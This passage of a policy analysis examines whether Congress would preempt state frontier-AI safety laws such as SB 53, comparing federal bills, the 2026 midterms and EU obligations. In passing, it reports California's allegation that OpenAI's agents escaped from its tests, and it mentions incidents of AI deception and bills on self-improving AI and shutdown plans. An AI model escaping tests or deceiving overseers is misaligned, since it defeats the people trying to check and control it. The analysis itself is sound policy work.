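The White House then asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", in a four-page framework published on 20 March. The framework would also have barred states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that others commit with their models. Just Security expects the state laws on frontier safety to be among the main targets. The only duties the framework would have placed on developers in return concerned child safety.

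When courts decide whether a state law places an "undue burden" on interstate commerce, they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. The White House's "undue burden" test doesn't consider those benefits. California could argue that SB 53 passes the test anyway, because publishing and following a framework costs a company like Google very little. That argument wouldn't help against the separate bar on regulating development.

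If Congress had enacted the framework as written, the second and third premises would both have been true. But the framework was only a request, and the bills that followed took several approaches. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the centre of federal AI policy and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices. Jung thinks their bill would preempt state laws by implication, which would make the third premise true by leaving no state duties and only voluntary federal practices. The bill probably wouldn't have that effect, because courts infer this kind of preemption, as Bullock explains, when federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field, and voluntary advice falls far short of that.

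### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and imposed binding federal duties instead. Frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, report serious incidents, and obtain independent audits. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that companies could face civil penalties for breaking key obligations.

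In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls this the best federal framework yet proposed and argues that its duties could be stronger than the states'. Some of the transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word, but the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for the documents. xAI meets SB 53's requirements with what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

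The audit rules differ in the same way. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock fears that auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed auditors and could have revoked their licences. It would have had $100 million a year to spend.

The draft didn't clearly provide a penalty for inadequate safeguards, so a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might have been free to ignore the auditor's findings. Its whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, while SB 53 also protects risk staff who report a catastrophic danger. Trahan's office indicated it might fix both gaps. Even so, the third premise is false for this draft, because Congress would have replaced the state duties with federal ones, some of them tougher.

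Bullock nevertheless concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would override so much state law. Many Democrats also disliked it. Their House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and settle doubtful cases in the states' favour.

### How much the draft would have overridden

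The draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. He expects them to consider a law's effects as well as what it appears to regulate. A law that a company could obey only by changing how it develops AI would then be preempted, even if its text covered only sales or use. Bullock thinks this reading would preempt a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, and might threaten child-safety rules for chatbots in states such as Idaho.

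Neil Chilson replies in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". The draft defined a model as a set of weights, so a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's weights is developing a product, not a model. The draft also expressly preserved state laws on what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model. Chilson argues that a chatbot company in Idaho can meet that state's rules with filters, age settings and warnings, without retraining a model. He accepts that the draft would have preempted a few other laws, including parts of a California statute that requires developers to document their training data.

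Chilson has the better reading of the chatbot laws, but the disagreement matters more for a law on the boundary between development and deployment. If California repealed SB 53 and instead banned the sale of any frontier model that outside biologists hadn't tested, the clause Chilson relies on would seem to protect the new law from preemption, because a sale happens on deployment. But a developer could obey the law only by having the model tested before release, and the draft counted evaluation before release as development. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let California control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. That precedent makes it more likely that the new law would be preempted too.

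Under either reading, the main parts of the three frontier laws would have been preempted, because a duty to manage risk while building a model regulates development. Some smaller parts might have survived, such as the duty to report incidents involving a model already on sale.

Bullock worries more about laws that the states haven't passed yet. A three-year ban that began in early 2027 would have lasted until early 2030, and he expects legislators to want stronger rules as models improve. On 7 December 2026, for example, California lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An AI that retrains itself is a clear case of model development, so the June draft would probably have blocked the moratorium. EU rules wouldn't have filled that gap, because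 neither the AI Act nor the Code bans self-improving AI.

### Congress after the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Like the state laws, it set its threshold at 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that state attorneys general could ask to receive the incident reports that developers sent to Washington. In their summary, the sponsors still promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

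By September, senators were negotiating a much stricter proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. Developers would no longer have had duties to California, but a federal regulator would have had more power over their releases than any state has.

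Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the talks soon ran into disagreements over how far to go. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer but none had reached the floor.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The three main frontier bills under consideration by early December would set minimum standards and leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The June draft would have temporarily barred states from exceeding its standards. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

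- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies sell them or use them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
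- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, which Trahan has put forward without Obernolte, relies on independent auditors and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. Most of the bill has an 18-month delay, so if Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, those provisions wouldn't take effect until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

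| Proposal | Effect on the states' frontier laws | Binding federal duties in return | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would have blocked them | None | Senate rejected it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; lawsuits and pressure over funding | None | State laws still stand |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Would override them | Child safety only | Not enacted |
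| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would override their main duties for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits | Not enacted |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | Duty of care; government power to block models | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts | Stronger state laws would survive | Yes, though FRONTIER sets no safety standards | Pending |

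Only the moratorium and the White House recommendations fit both the second and third premises, and the election made a law like either much less likely. Republicans already needed several Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a Senate minority hold up a bill. From January they won't control the agenda in either chamber.

Democrats can't easily pass a federal floor either. They will need Republican votes to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto what they pass unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him. So the state laws will most likely stay in force in 2027 without a federal statute above them. Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, but think the elections could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

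### Law that isn't about frontier models

The first premise leaves out laws that apply to everyone. Negligence, public nuisance and consumer protection law all create binding duties, and California is suing OpenAI under the last two. The later version of the moratorium, the White House recommendations and the June draft all exempted "generally applicable" state laws, meaning those that don't single out AI.

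That exemption is weaker than it looks. Just Security argues that AI companies oppose new laws by saying existing law is enough, then tell judges that existing law doesn't fit AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that product liability law doesn't apply because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy.

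The White House also wanted to protect developers from state penalties for other people's crimes. If criminals used Heron to rob a retailer, that protection might cover Heron's developer. It would help OpenAI much less in the California case, where the state alleges that the company's own agents escaped from its tests. A harder problem would arise if California won and a judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models. The order would rest on a general law but would regulate AI development, and the recommendations didn't settle which of those facts should determine whether it was preempted.

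General law also can't replace SB 53, because it usually applies after something has gone wrong and doesn't require a company to write a safety framework. Suppose Kestrel's developer skipped the biology test it had promised. If the promise was still on its website, California might sue the company for misleading the public, with or without SB 53. But without SB 53, the company could take the framework down the next day, and no state law would require it to publish another.

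Washington also has its own powers. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so compliance may depend on companies' willingness to cooperate or their fear of another export order.

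Bullock cites the June order as the reason Congress should act, since without a statute the executive branch will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers designed for other purposes. Preemption alone would therefore leave Brussels as the only authority with a standing set of safety duties written for frontier models, though not the only one able to penalise an American developer or stop a release.

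### What developers would no longer owe

If Congress entirely overrode the three state laws in 2028, after Illinois's audits had begun, without replacing them, the effect on a large frontier developer would depend on whether it sold its models in the EU. The middle column applies to a developer that has signed the Code.

| State duty | Developer that sells in the EU | Developer that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
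| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Still owes the AI Office a full framework; the public might see only a summary, or nothing | Gone |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | Still owes the AI Office a report; publishes a summary only where necessary | Gone |
| Report critical safety incidents | Still reports the harms the Code lists; no deadline for deception that harms nobody | Gone |
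| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Gone, though reports on models for sale contain some of the information | Gone |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Gone; the Code's outside testing of models remains, with its exceptions | Gone |
| Protect risk staff who report catastrophic dangers | Promises under the Code not to retaliate; general whistleblower laws remain | Only general whistleblower laws remain |

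If state laws were preempted, a developer that sells in Europe would still have to do most of the same safety work, including testing for biological and cyber risks, but far fewer people would see the results. It would report to officials in Brussels, who must keep much of the material confidential. A company that hadn't signed the Code, such as Meta, would have to satisfy Article 55 in some other way and might publish even less.

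The right-hand column contains few companies, because the leading American developers all want European customers. The column matters more for particular models, such as Osprey, which Heron's developer uses only for its own research. If European staff never use Osprey, the summaries the company sends to the states are probably the only regular reports it must make about the model's risks. Preemption would end those reports, and no authority, including Brussels, would have binding frontier rules that applied to Osprey.

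A staggered launch would create a shorter gap. If a company released a model in California on 1 May and in Europe on 1 July, Americans could use it for two months before the company had to give the AI Office a full report, and the company would not have to give the American public any report.

Much less would change for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, because the state duties for individual models don't cover them now.

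Preemption could also weaken Europe's influence inside the United States. Under SB 53, California can currently enforce OpenAI's published promise to assess harmful manipulation, a risk category that comes from the EU's Code. Without that law, OpenAI would owe the assessment only to the Commission, which can order a model off the European market but can't stop OpenAI from selling it in California.
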